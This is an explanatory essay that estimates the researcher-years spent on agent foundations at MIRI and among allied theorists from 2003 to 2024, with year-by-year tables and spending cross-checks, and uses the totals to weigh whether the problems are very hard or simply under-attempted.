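# How many researcher-years went into agent foundations, and what that says about how hard the problems are

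## The problems, the people who worked on them, and the disputed conclusion

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on how agents reason, decide and pursue goals, meant as groundwork for aligning advanced AI. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and an AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues goals that are good for people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led the field for about a decade. In mid-2024 its Agent Foundations team left the institute with the main problems still open. Some observers conclude that the problems are extraordinarily hard, or that people are not clever enough to solve them. Others reply that hardly anyone tried. Judging between these views depends partly on knowing how many people worked on the problems and for how long, but people in the debate seldom give that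 figure.

### What the field is for

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein, was the programme's founding statement. It argued that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a system smarter than its designers, because the system may find strategies that none of them imagined. It said designers also need to know exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for intelligent agents in general what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, since the position on the board does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of moves and replies. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the idea of it a programmer would struggle to explain why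 a practical shortcut should work.

They looked for questions that were concrete enough to allow immediate progress, that few people were already studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. The first two criteria matter for the later dispute. A question can allow immediate progress and still be very far from an answer, so the agenda was not predicting early success when it used the word "tractable". And a programme that picks neglected questions will start with very few people.

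### Three of the problems

One problem is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted. A person who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, but ordinary probability theory forbids this. The theory requires that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. If the claim about pi is true, it follows logically from every other mathematical statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which is certain. A reasoner who obeys the theory therefore cannot doubt any mathematical fact, however long the calculation needed to establish it. Real reasoners, human or artificial, are often in doubt about such facts, for example when they ask what a piece of software will do before they run it.

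In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues offered a method for assigning such probabilities and refining them over time. They called it a partial solution of theoretical interest but no practical use. They also noted that, across the whole subject, it is unclear what a satisfactory answer would look like. Researchers therefore list properties a good reasoner should have and investigate which of them can hold together. Sometimes the properties conflict. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed an attractive way of assigning the probabilities, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no computer could even approximate it.

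Another problem is how an agent should decide when others can predict or copy it. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each choose whether to stay silent or betray the other. Suppose both serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other serves three years. Betrayal saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, so a reasoner who treats the other's choice as fixed will betray. But if the other prisoner is a perfect copy, running the same program on the same inputs, their choices must match. Both then serve either one year or two, so silence is better.

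That observation is hard to turn into a general rule. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it took another means reasoning about something that cannot occur. Soares and Fallenstein asked what else should change along with the imagined choice. For example, should the choice made by a copy written in a different programming language change too, or by a copy that behaves identically only 98% of the time? If the 98% holds whichever choice the agent makes, the average prison sentence is 1.04 years for silence and 1.96 for betrayal, but no agreed theory settles whether the agent may assume that it holds. AI systems could face this problem in practice, because other parties may act on well-informed predictions of what a system will do.

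Another problem is how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself, which matters if an AI system improves its own design. The parent cannot check in advance what the successor would do in every situation, because a successor whose every move it could predict would not be smarter in any useful sense. The parent has to reason in general terms instead, but formal logic blocks the natural argument, which is that the successor reasons as the parent does and the parent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's is sound too. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Martin Löb later proved a stronger result. If such a system proves, for some statement P, that a proof of P would guarantee P's truth, then the system proves P outright. A system that trusted its own proofs in this way for every statement would therefore prove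 every statement, including false ones. In the simplest models, a parent can vouch only for successors that reason from weaker axioms than its own, which is the opposite of what an agent trying to improve needs.

The agenda also included other problems, such as how to build an agent that does not resist correction. In *Embedded Agency*, a later restatement, MIRI (2018) presented them all as approaches to the single difficulty that nobody knows how to characterise good reasoning and good decisions for an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about. The three examples fit that description fairly well, because an agent inside the world has limited time to calculate, may share the world with copies of itself, and can build or become something it does not fully understand.

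### How MIRI divides its history

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) recapped that year's strategy update, which divided the institute's history by main focus. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build communities and fields of inquiry focused on reducing existential risk and improving reasoning. In 2013 its focus became agent foundations, alongside efforts to get the young alignment field outside MIRI off to a good start. From 2017 to 2020, it mainly pursued a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research, which its leaders later stopped treating as their main hope. It then spent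 two years looking for better plans. Since 2023 it has put policy and communications first.

These dates are a poor guide to when people were doing agent foundations. In 2018, well inside the engineering period, MIRI reported that agent foundations remained a priority "in parallel" with the new directions and that it was still hiring for the older programme, though "at a much slower pace". Smaller-scale support continued in 2021–2022. A count of the effort therefore has to follow individual researchers, because a count based on the institute's main focus would leave out several years of work.

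The team's closure in 2024 is, on its own, weak evidence that the problems are hard. According to MIRI (2024), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had set up and sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that agent foundations work would give significant results "within the relevant timeframes", because AI capabilities were advancing so fast. The same programme could look promising to someone who expects superintelligence in fifty years and hopeless to someone who expects it in five, even if they agree about how hard the mathematics is.

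### Three explanations

A researcher-year is one person working full time on research for one year, so four people working half time for three years supply six researcher-years. The difficulty of a problem is the number of researcher-years that researchers of a stated ability would need to solve it. Ability is part of the definition because a problem that would take an ordinary mathematician a lifetime might take an exceptional one a summer.

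To say that the problems are very hard is to say that researchers like those who tried would need many researcher-years, perhaps thousands, to solve them. The claim that human ability is insufficient is stronger. It says that no realistic number of researchers at today's level would succeed, although more capable minds might. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of this claim in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think humans are nowhere near solving alignment, though they do not regard it as fundamentally unsolvable. Worse, they think people at the present level cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely feels like a solution. They compare this situation to that of the alchemists, who were sure they were making progress. They suggest that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein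 or John von Neumann might notice their own errors before seeing their ideas fail in practice.

They are writing there about alignment as a whole, of which agent foundations is one part, and they argue more from the history of science than from MIRI's record. That record becomes relevant when someone asks for evidence from the problems themselves, because a decade of specialised work without a solution looks like such evidence.

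The rival explanation is that too few people worked on the problems for the lack of a solution to be strong evidence that they are hard. In the comments on *What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one participant wrote, "We haven't seriously tried to have physics-like theories of intelligence!" In this commenter's view, only MIRI and various academics had come close to trying, with far less effort than has gone into improving deep learning. Another participant doubted that such theories exist, because intelligence may be too complicated for any theory to describe more than an absurdly simplified case. Someone replied that motion looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, as did life before Darwin. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that intelligence will turn out the same way. If the doubter is right, more researcher-years would achieve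 little.

The three explanations concern different quantities, so more than one can be true, although people often argue as though they exclude each other. In a rough model, researchers solve a problem once the researcher-years they have spent, *E*, reach the number that people of their ability would need, *D*. The lack of a solution then shows only that *E* is smaller than *D*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *E* is 10. If *D* is 50, the problem is moderately hard and the shortage of effort explains the lack of a solution. If *D* is 5,000, the problem is very hard and it is also true that too little was tried. If *D* has no finite value for people at today's level, human ability is insufficient, and ten researcher-years were still far too few to find that out. In all three cases, an observer in 2024 would have seen a small team and no solution.

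Low effort is thus a possible confound, meaning a factor that could produce the observed result even if the problems were not very hard. Showing that the effort was small would remove one reason for thinking the problems very hard, but it would not weaken any other reasons or show that the problems are easy.

### What depends on the answer

Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They propose enhancing human cognition first, for instance by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and leaving alignment to the smarter people who result. They think it very uncertain that enhancement would work in practice, and they want a halt to frontier AI development before anything else. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that alignment would still require large numbers of enhanced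 researchers working for years or decades.

The explanations suggest different funding choices. If ability is the limit, hiring more researchers at today's level will not produce a solution, and money spent on enhancement may do more good. If low effort is enough to explain the record, funders could first try the more ordinary approach of training and paying many more people to work on the problems for a long time. Both plans take time, so a halt to AI development could help either one.

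The ability explanation also doesn't make present-day theory worthless. A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was surprised that the institute would part with its theorists while campaigning for a pause. The commenter argued that even if the plan is to pause and let smarter people finish the job, one would presumably want to give them as much prior work as possible.

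## Staffing records: the researcher-years at MIRI

MIRI paid for roughly 43 researcher-years of agent foundations research between 2003 and mid-2024, though the public evidence is consistent with a total anywhere from 26 to 86. This narrow count includes only the time that MIRI's paid researchers spent on agent foundations. It excludes engineers, unpaid collaborators, research associates and workshop participants.

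Most of the evidence comes from fundraising posts, in which MIRI named new recruits and gave the size of the team but rarely explained how people divided their time. The posts also include plans that MIRI did not carry out. *Targets 1 and 2* (MIRI, 2015) said that donations of $500,000 would let the institute expand to a core research team of about ten. On the last day of that fundraiser, MIRI (2015) reported that donors had given $543,373. In September 2016, more than a year later, MIRI (2016) put its technical research staff at seven. A count of researcher-years has to start from the dates when people arrived and left, because hiring targets would inflate it.

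### 2015 as a worked example

The records for 2015 are unusually good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein were on the research team all year, contributing 2.0 researcher-years. Patrick LaVictoire joined in March (0.83), Jessica Taylor on 1 August (0.42), and Andrew Critch on 1 September (0.33). The total of about 3.6 is consistent with the July fundraising post, in which MIRI described a three-person research team over the previous twelve months and expected five people by September.

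This figure may be too high, mainly because Yudkowsky had other projects. He finished a long serial novel in March 2015, and a book of his collected essays on rationality came out the same month. The others also had duties besides research. Over the previous year the team had run workshops, attended conferences, visited AI companies and recruited. In answers on the Effective Altruism Forum, MIRI (2016) guessed that it spent about six hours on research for each hour on outreach. If Yudkowsky gave half his time to research, and everyone lost a seventh of their research time to outreach, the total for 2015 is 2.6 researcher-years.

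It may also be too low. Nate Soares was a researcher until he became executive director in early June, and those five months add 0.42 researcher-years. He kept contributing to the research afterwards, though he described his main role as administrative. Scott Garrabrant joined near the end of the year. Two interns started in the summer. Jack Gallagher worked on formalising some of MIRI's tools in type theory, a branch of logic suited to computer-checked proofs, and Kaya Stechly helped write up results. Allowing Soares a quarter of his time after June, Garrabrant two months and the interns four months each brings the year's total to 5.0.

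The two largest corrections nearly cancel. Removing half of Yudkowsky's year subtracts 0.5 researcher-years, and restoring Soares's five months adds 0.42. So 3.6 is a reasonable central value, even though it probably counts too much time for Yudkowsky and too little for Soares.

MIRI also announced in August that Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer, would join in the fall. In December it said he had deferred until 2016, and in October 2016 it still listed him among people who had signed on to join. Counting him from his announced start would have added about 1.25 researcher-years by the end of 2016, though he had not yet arrived. The narrow count therefore leaves out announced hires until a later record shows them at work. Abram Demski had also signed on but not yet started in October 2016. He did join, and the count includes him from 2017.

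Researcher-years also don't reflect long hours. In 2016 MIRI staff typically worked 40 to 50 hours a week, and some worked 60 to 100 at busy times. MIRI put little weight on these figures for researchers, and mentioned that Garrabrant had come up with logical induction on his walk to work.

### Before 2013

The main source for the early years is Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology of appointments, publications and events. It does not list working hours, so every researcher-year figure before 2013 is an estimate.

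Much of the activity it lists was not research. Tyler Emerson ran the institute from 2004 to 2009, and Michael Vassar was its president from 2009 to 2012. Michael Anissimov handled advocacy and later media. Every year from 2006 to 2012, the institute held the Singularity Summit, a public conference on the future of AI and other technologies.

Job titles can also mislead. Ben Goertzel became Director of Research in September 2007, but he worked on cognitive architectures, which are designs for building a general AI. His project OpenCog took on eleven interns in the summer of 2008 with money from Google. A count of research posts would show a burst of activity that year, but hardly any of it would be agent foundations.

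That leaves Yudkowsky, whose time is hard to divide between research and other work. In 2004 he wrote "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", about what goals a superintelligent AI ought to have, which fits the definition of agent foundations fairly well. He also published a tutorial on Bayesian reasoning in 2003 and an essay on the nature of technical explanation in 2005. He spent much of 2006 to 2009 on a long series of essays about rationality, and founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. His novel, a Harry Potter story with rationalist themes, began to appear in 2010. All this writing helped MIRI find its later researchers, but that isn't a reason to count the time he spent on it as research.

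A central estimate of 0.3 researcher-years per year seems fair for 2003 to 2008, with a low of 0.1 and a high of 1.0, which would mean Yudkowsky worked on agent foundations full time. For 2009 to 2012, the central estimate is 0.5, with a range of 0.2 to 2.0. In 2009 MIRI started bringing in visiting fellows for several weeks at a time, some of whom worked on how to make an AI safe, and in November 2012 it held a week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection. The central estimates for the ten years add up to 3.8 researcher-years. Anyone who regards the rationality essays as conceptual groundwork for the later mathematics will prefer a total closer to the high estimate of 14.

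### From 2013 to 2017

Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013, but the staff to pursue it came later. In MIRI's 2016 account of its shift from outreach to research, the first additions it mentioned were Fallenstein and Soares, in 2014. Apart from the workshops, the programme may have had little more than one paid researcher in 2013. The central value for that year is 1.0 researcher-years, an estimate made without a list of research staff.

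The dates for 2014 are better. Fallenstein joined in March, and Rice dates a round of hiring that included Soares to mid-March. With Yudkowsky, that makes 2.6 researcher-years. Rice mentions "several new researchers", so the high value of 3.5 allows for one more person from March.

By the start of 2016 the team had six members: the five from the previous autumn and Garrabrant. The September figure of seven was six research fellows and one assistant research fellow. It excluded Soares, two researchers who had signed on but not yet arrived, and Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, a separately funded forecasting project.

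In July 2016 the institute had published another agenda, on aligning systems that resemble advanced versions of existing machine learning. It expected to spend about half of its research time on this agenda and the other half on agent foundations. Rice's *AI Watch*, a website that tracks people in AI safety, provides a rough check on that division. It lists Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and Yudkowsky under the machine-learning agenda, and Yudkowsky, Garrabrant and Demski under embedded agency, the later name for much of agent foundations. If Yudkowsky's time is split evenly between the two, the machine-learning agenda had three and a half of the seven staff, exactly half the team. The entries have no dates, so the match may be partly luck.

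Six people for seven months and half of seven people for five months gives 5.0 researcher-years for 2016. Even this may count too much of Yudkowsky's time, because MIRI commissioned him that year to write explanations of AI alignment for a website called Arbital. But the figure could also be too low, because much of the machine-learning agenda was theoretical. Counting that whole agenda as agent foundations, and adding interns and a quarter of Soares's time, raises the 2016 total to 7.3.

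By July 2017, LaVictoire and Taylor had left and Critch was on leave. They had been pursuing the machine-learning agenda, so MIRI cut it back. If the team had eight members in the first half of the year, counting Demski, and spent half its time on agent foundations, and the five who remained then worked on it full time, the total for 2017 is 4.5 researcher-years. In December, MIRI (2017) described its recent research as focused heavily on decision theory and on agents that are part of their environment, which supports assuming a high share for agent foundations. But MIRI was also starting to explore other directions, and outsiders can't tell how much of the autumn those took up.

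### Engineers and unpublished work, 2018 to 2020

At the end of 2017, MIRI planned to hire around ten research staff within two years, "mostly software engineers". The first two it named were Jesse Liptrap, who had worked on Google's Knowledge Graph, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at a search startup. Two years later, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff and that a ninth would start in February 2020, bringing the total to 20. The team must therefore have had eleven people at the end of 2017. If it grew steadily, it averaged about 13 people in 2018 and 17 in 2019.

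"Research staff" by then covered very different jobs. Edward Kmett was working on programming languages that would be efficient and allow formal guarantees. Evan Hubinger was studying how to ensure that a trained system pursues the goal its designers intended, as part of a different approach to alignment. Jeremy Schlatter was a software engineer who had contributed to a game-playing bot at OpenAI. A significant part of the institute's work was programming in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers. None of this work appears to belong in the narrow count.

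Garrabrant and Demski clearly belong in the count. They published a series of essays on embedded agency in late 2018, and Demski spent 2019 moving from traditional decision theory towards theories in which an agent learns. The low value for each of these years is 2.0, counting only the two of them. Even that is slightly high, since Garrabrant also co-wrote papers in 2019 on risks from machine-learning systems and on whether AI systems should model human beings.

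The central value is 4.0, twice as many, to allow for colleagues who worked on agent foundations but whom MIRI didn't name, and for others who spent part of their time on it. This is 31% of the average team in 2018, 24% in 2019 and 20% in 2020. A falling share is plausible, because MIRI had said it was hiring much more slowly for the older programme. The 4.0 is a judgement that no document confirms.

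Published papers are less help than usual in counting MIRI's researcher-years on agent foundations from 2018 on. That year MIRI adopted a policy of keeping its research private unless it had a reason to publish, and in 2019 it acknowledged that most of its work was not public-facing. A theorist who published nothing in a given year might have switched to engineering, made no progress, or written something for colleagues only.

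Secrecy also makes it hard to separate the two kinds of work. Soares reported in 2019 that people on the newer research sometimes realised that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and hierarchies, was the right tool for three apparently unrelated problems. That sounds closer to agent foundations than to software engineering. If MIRI published those results, an outsider might count a good part of the newer research as conceptual work on agents. The high value therefore includes half the average team, or 6.5 people in 2018, 8.5 in 2019 and 10 in 2020. The twentieth team member in 2020 was an announced hire, a kind not counted for 2015, but leaving her out would lower the 2020 figure by only half a researcher-year.

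Demski later concluded that secrecy had slowed the research. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that secret work lacks the feedback that public work receives, and noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, a researcher-year in this period produced less progress than one in 2015. The count does not adjust for that, because it measures time spent and nobody has measured the loss.

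### The last years of the team

MIRI (2024) recalled that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. There is no known headcount of its theorists for those years. Garrabrant was certainly active. In October 2020 he introduced Cartesian frames, a way of describing the boundary between an agent and its world, and in May 2021 he presented finite factored sets, a new way of modelling cause and effect.

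The best clue to the team's size is the announcement of its closure. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* said that "Scott Garrabrant and others" would leave at the end of June. Demski was one of the others, and the plural implies at least one more. The central value for 2021, 2022 and 2023 is therefore three people a year, assuming the team did not change much before it closed. The low value is 2.0, for Garrabrant and Demski. The high value is 6.0, double the central one, because people could have left before the announcement.

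Three people working from January through June 2024 would supply 1.5 researcher-years, but they did not spend all that time on research. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under the institute's legal and financial umbrella before deciding to part ways. Demski wrote that taking part in this process, and then applying for grants and job hunting, consumed much of his research time in the first half of the year. If the whole team lost a third of its time, 1.0 researcher-year remains. Demski expected to continue working on agent foundations, but the narrow count excludes his later work because MIRI no longer paid him.

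### The count year by year

"Estimate" marks a year without a staffing source. "Share estimated" marks a year for which MIRI gave the size of its research team but not the share of the team's time spent on agent foundations.

| Year | Low | Central | High | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: Bayes tutorial |
| 2004 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: essay on an AI's goals |
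| 2005 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: essay and book chapters |
| 2006 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: first summit |
| 2007 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: Goertzel not counted |
| 2008 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: OpenCog not counted |
| 2009 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: visiting fellows begin |
| 2010 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: serial novel begins |
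| 2011 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: new executive director |
| 2012 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Estimate | Rice's timeline: first logic workshop |
| 2013 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | Estimate | MIRI, October 2016: additions begin in 2014 |
| 2014 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 | Start dates known | MIRI, August 2015; Rice's timeline |
| 2015 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 | Start dates known | MIRI, August 2015 |
| 2016 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 7.3 | Headcount and share known | MIRI, September 2016 |
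| 2017 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 8.5 | Share estimated | MIRI, December 2017; Rice's timeline |
| 2018 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | Estimate | Between the 2017 and 2019 headcounts in MIRI, December 2019 |
| 2019 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 | Share estimated | MIRI, December 2019 |
| 2020 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | Share estimated | MIRI, December 2019 |
| 2021 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | Estimate | MIRI, 2024: research scaled back |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | Estimate | MIRI, 2024: research scaled back |
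| 2023 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | Estimate | MIRI, 2024: turn to governance |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Closing date known, headcount estimated | *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*; *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* |
| **Total** | **25.8** | **42.5** | **86.3** | | |

The decimals are kept to show the arithmetic, and the estimates are not that precise. The records give both arrival dates and a reasonably clear account of what people were working on only for 2014, 2015 and 2016. Those three years account for 11.2 researcher-years, about a quarter of the central total. The six years from 2018 to 2023 account for half of the central total and half of the gap between the low and high totals.

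Adding up all the low values, or all the high ones, gives totals that are unlikely but not absurd. If the errors in different years were independent, some would cancel and these totals would exaggerate the uncertainty, but many of the errors are shared. A wrong guess about how Yudkowsky spends his time affects most of the early years in the same direction, and a wrong guess about how many theorists MIRI kept after 2017 affects six or seven later ones.

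### Checking the count against the money

MIRI's spending offers a partly independent check on the headcounts, since salaries were its largest expense. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, estimated that $1.5 million a year would pay for four to six more researchers, or $250,000 to $375,000 each, including whatever support they would need. If the headcounts are about right, MIRI's yearly spending divided by the size of its whole research team should fall roughly in that range.

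| Year | Spending or budget | Average research team | Dollars per researcher | Central narrow count | Dollars per researcher-year in the narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95 million | 2.6 | 365,000 | 2.6 | 365,000 |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | 3.6 | 460,000 | 3.6 | 460,000 |
| 2016 | $1.73 million | 6.4 | 270,000 | 5.0 | 350,000 |
| 2017 | $1.9 million | about 8 | 240,000 | 4.5 | 420,000 |
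| 2019 | $6 million | about 17 | 350,000 | 4.0 | 1,500,000 |

The cost per member of the whole team is close to Open Philanthropy's range in every year except 2015. That year MIRI ran a series of workshops and a three-week summer programme, and its budget also paid for Soares and the interns, whom the central count omits. Dividing the 2015 budget by the high count of 5.0 instead gives $330,000 per member, which is not unusual.

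MIRI's 2017 spending also fits its staffing record. In April, MIRI had expected to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million. It spent less, which it attributed to higher turnover among its researchers that left it with fewer net additions than planned. At Open Philanthropy's rates, the shortfall corresponds to roughly one or two researchers.

MIRI spent $6 million in 2019, or $1.5 million for each of the four researcher-years in the central count. The figure is so high mostly because the spending also covered engineering research, which that count leaves out. At Open Philanthropy's rates, $6 million would pay for 16 to 24 researchers. MIRI had about 17, so the size of the whole team is believable. If the four people in the central count cost as much as their colleagues, they accounted for about $1.4 million of the spending.

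Hiring still cost much more than MIRI had planned. In 2017 it expected ten new research staff to raise its 2019 budget to $3.5 million, an increase of $160,000 per hire. It added eight, and its spending rose by about $510,000 per hire. Higher pay is one likely reason, since MIRI had said it would pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed. It also ran eight recruitment workshops for computer scientists in 2019. The published totals don't show how much pay and workshops each contributed, but neither would add theorists to the 17 people already in the calculation.

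The headcounts also limit how high the total could be. If every engineer and researcher on the team had worked full time on agent foundations from 2018 to 2020, those years would contribute 50 researcher-years instead of 12, and the central estimate of the total would rise to about 80. The total therefore could not reach the hundreds, whatever the unpublished work was about.

Spending is much less useful for estimating the number of researchers after 2020. Between 2019 and 2023, MIRI's annual expenses ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020, so spending stayed high even while alignment research shrank. At the 2019 cost per head, three theorists would account for about a fifth of the 2022 expenses and six for about two fifths, so the total is consistent with either number.

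At Open Philanthropy's rates, all the researcher-years in the central count would cost $11 million to $16 million, less than three years of MIRI's spending at its 2019 level.

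## Allied theorists and the combined total

By mid-2024, people outside MIRI had put about 67 researcher-years into agent foundations, working on the same problems as MIRI for the same purpose. Adding these to MIRI's 43 gives the middle count, which was roughly 110 when the MIRI team closed and about 150 by the end of September 2026. Many of the outsiders worked part time or on several subjects at once, so the plausible range for mid-2024 is wide, from 54 to 229.

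### Where a figure of 240 comes from

One public dataset seems to contradict MIRI's staffing record. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, with each one's founding year, any closing year and number of full-time equivalents. MIRI's entry, in the agent foundations category, runs from 2000 to 2024 and gives ten full-time equivalents. Ten full-time equivalents for 24 years would make 240 researcher-years, nearly six times the central narrow count and almost three times the highest one.

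McAleese wanted to know how fast the field had grown and did not do this multiplication himself, but his growth chart relies on the same assumption, that each organisation has had its listed headcount since it began. A commenter who had been around in 2015 thought the chart's figure for that year, about 50 people across all of AI safety, was too high and would have guessed at most 30. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to the assumption of constant headcounts.

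The assumption of ten people a year is far too high for MIRI's early years. It would mean 30 researcher-years from 2000 to 2002, before the institute turned to alignment, and another 100 from 2003 to 2012, when even the high estimate is 14 researcher-years. MIRI's whole research team did grow past ten people around the end of 2017, but by then the institute was mostly hiring engineers.

In an earlier version of the analysis, from 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew linearly to its current size. That assumption gives MIRI an average of 5.5 people and a total of 132 researcher-years, still well above the high estimate of 86. He noted that it works poorly for organisations that grow quickly and then level off. It also works poorly for MIRI, which had hardly any researchers for a decade, then grew, and later cut back.

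He called his headcounts intuitive guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. They may be good enough to describe the field in 2025, when MIRI's research team no longer existed, but a cumulative total needs a separate headcount for each year.

### Oxford's theorists and MIRI's associates

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. McAleese gave it ten full-time equivalents too, which would come to 190 researcher-years over its lifetime. Most of that time cannot have gone to agent foundations, because FHI's staff also studied ethics, forecasting and many other risks to humanity.

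FHI's main link to MIRI's programme was Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked with MIRI's researchers on corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that does not resist correction. The central estimate for FHI is one full-time equivalent from 2010 to 2021, or 12 researcher-years. Armstrong spent some of his time on other subjects, but colleagues such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom also did conceptual work on advanced AI. Over the same period, a third of a full-time equivalent would give 4 researcher-years, and two and a half would give 30. The estimate stops at 2021 because Armstrong then co-founded the company Aligned AI, which McAleese dated to 2022.

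Armstrong also appears on MIRI's team page as a research associate, the institute's title for an outside collaborator, so adding FHI's theorists to MIRI's associates would count him twice. The middle count therefore assigns each person to one group at a time. Abram Demski, for example, counts as an outsider in 2013, when he and Will Sawin published their impossibility result. He is in the narrow count from 2017 and has been an outsider again since July 2024.

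The other associate on that page is Vanessa Kosoy, whose listed job was algorithm engineer at Epicycle Technologies. Her learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines what it means for two agents to be aligned. McAleese listed her group, CORAL, with two full-time equivalents since 2017. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), part of a yearly series on who is working on what, put the agenda at three.

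Since Kosoy had another job, two full-time people in 2017 seems too many. The central estimate is a quarter of a full-time person in each of 2015 and 2016, one person from 2017 to 2020, two from 2021 to 2023, and three in the first half of 2024. That comes to 12 researcher-years. Using McAleese's two people from 2017 to 2023 would raise the total only to 16, so the early years matter less here than they do for MIRI.

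Other associates gave much less time. Ramana Kumar, a specialist in computer-checked proofs, worked with Benja Fallenstein on how a proof system can reason about its own reliability, which bears directly on the problem of trusting a successor. If five people like him gave a tenth of their working time for six years, they supplied 3 researcher-years. If they gave a quarter, they supplied 7.5. This estimate also covers Demski's work before MIRI hired him.

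### Spare time and workshops

Some of the field's best-known ideas came from people who were not paid to work on them. In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory on the forum LessWrong. In this theory, an agent works out which policy, covering every observation it might make, would have been best from the start. It then follows that policy rather than choosing the action that looks best given what it has just observed. Other forum members spent years turning the proposal into mathematics and looking for cases where it led to bad decisions.

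Nobody recorded their hours. Lists of members don't help much, since Rice describes an entry on *AI Watch* as "mostly a sociological indication" of belonging to the community. A reasonable guess is ten people at four hours a week from 2009 to 2013, and three people at the same rate from 2014 to mid-2024. Four hours is a tenth of a working week, so the first period comes to 5 researcher-years and the second to 3.2. Even if everyone worked twice those hours, the total would be only about 16.

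Hours are a poor measure of what these people contributed. Dai may have spent a few weeks on the original idea, and other researchers then worked on it for years. But the same is true of the idea Scott Garrabrant had on his walk to work, and both are counted the same way.

Workshops bring together many people for a short time. In 2015 MIRI ran a three-week summer programme. Suppose 15 people from outside the institute attended all of it:

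- 15 people for 3 weeks make 45 person-weeks.
- At 48 working weeks to the year, that is 0.94 researcher-years.
- If half the time went on teaching, 0.47 researcher-years of research remain.

MIRI staff who taught at the programme add nothing, because the narrow count already covers their whole year.

A one-week research workshop with eight outsiders adds 0.17 researcher-years if all of the time is research. Twenty such workshops and five summer programmes would add 5.7. Since 2022, mentoring schemes such as MATS, which pairs trainees with established researchers, have done some of what these workshops and programmes did. Five trainees a year for ten weeks, with half their time counted as research, add 1.3 researcher-years by mid-2024, for a total of 7.0. This total excludes MIRI's eight workshops for computer scientists in 2019, which were mainly for recruitment.

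Conferences hardly change the total. A hundred people meeting for five days spend about two researcher-years, but the count would already include most of that time.

### Independent researchers and the yearly surveys

John Wentworth is probably the most prominent of the independent theorists. He and David Lorell study the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world's structure would lead very different minds to learn some of the same summaries of it, such as "tree" or "pressure". If so, researchers might be able to find the concepts people care about inside an AI system and use them to specify its goals.

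The Shallow reviews for 2024 and 2025 both put natural abstractions at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents, a range they also use for many other agendas. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, nine agendas fit the definition of agent foundations reasonably well. Three have exact estimates, which add up to 5.5. The other six each have the range of 1 to 10, so the whole group could have had from 11.5 to 65.5 full-time equivalents.

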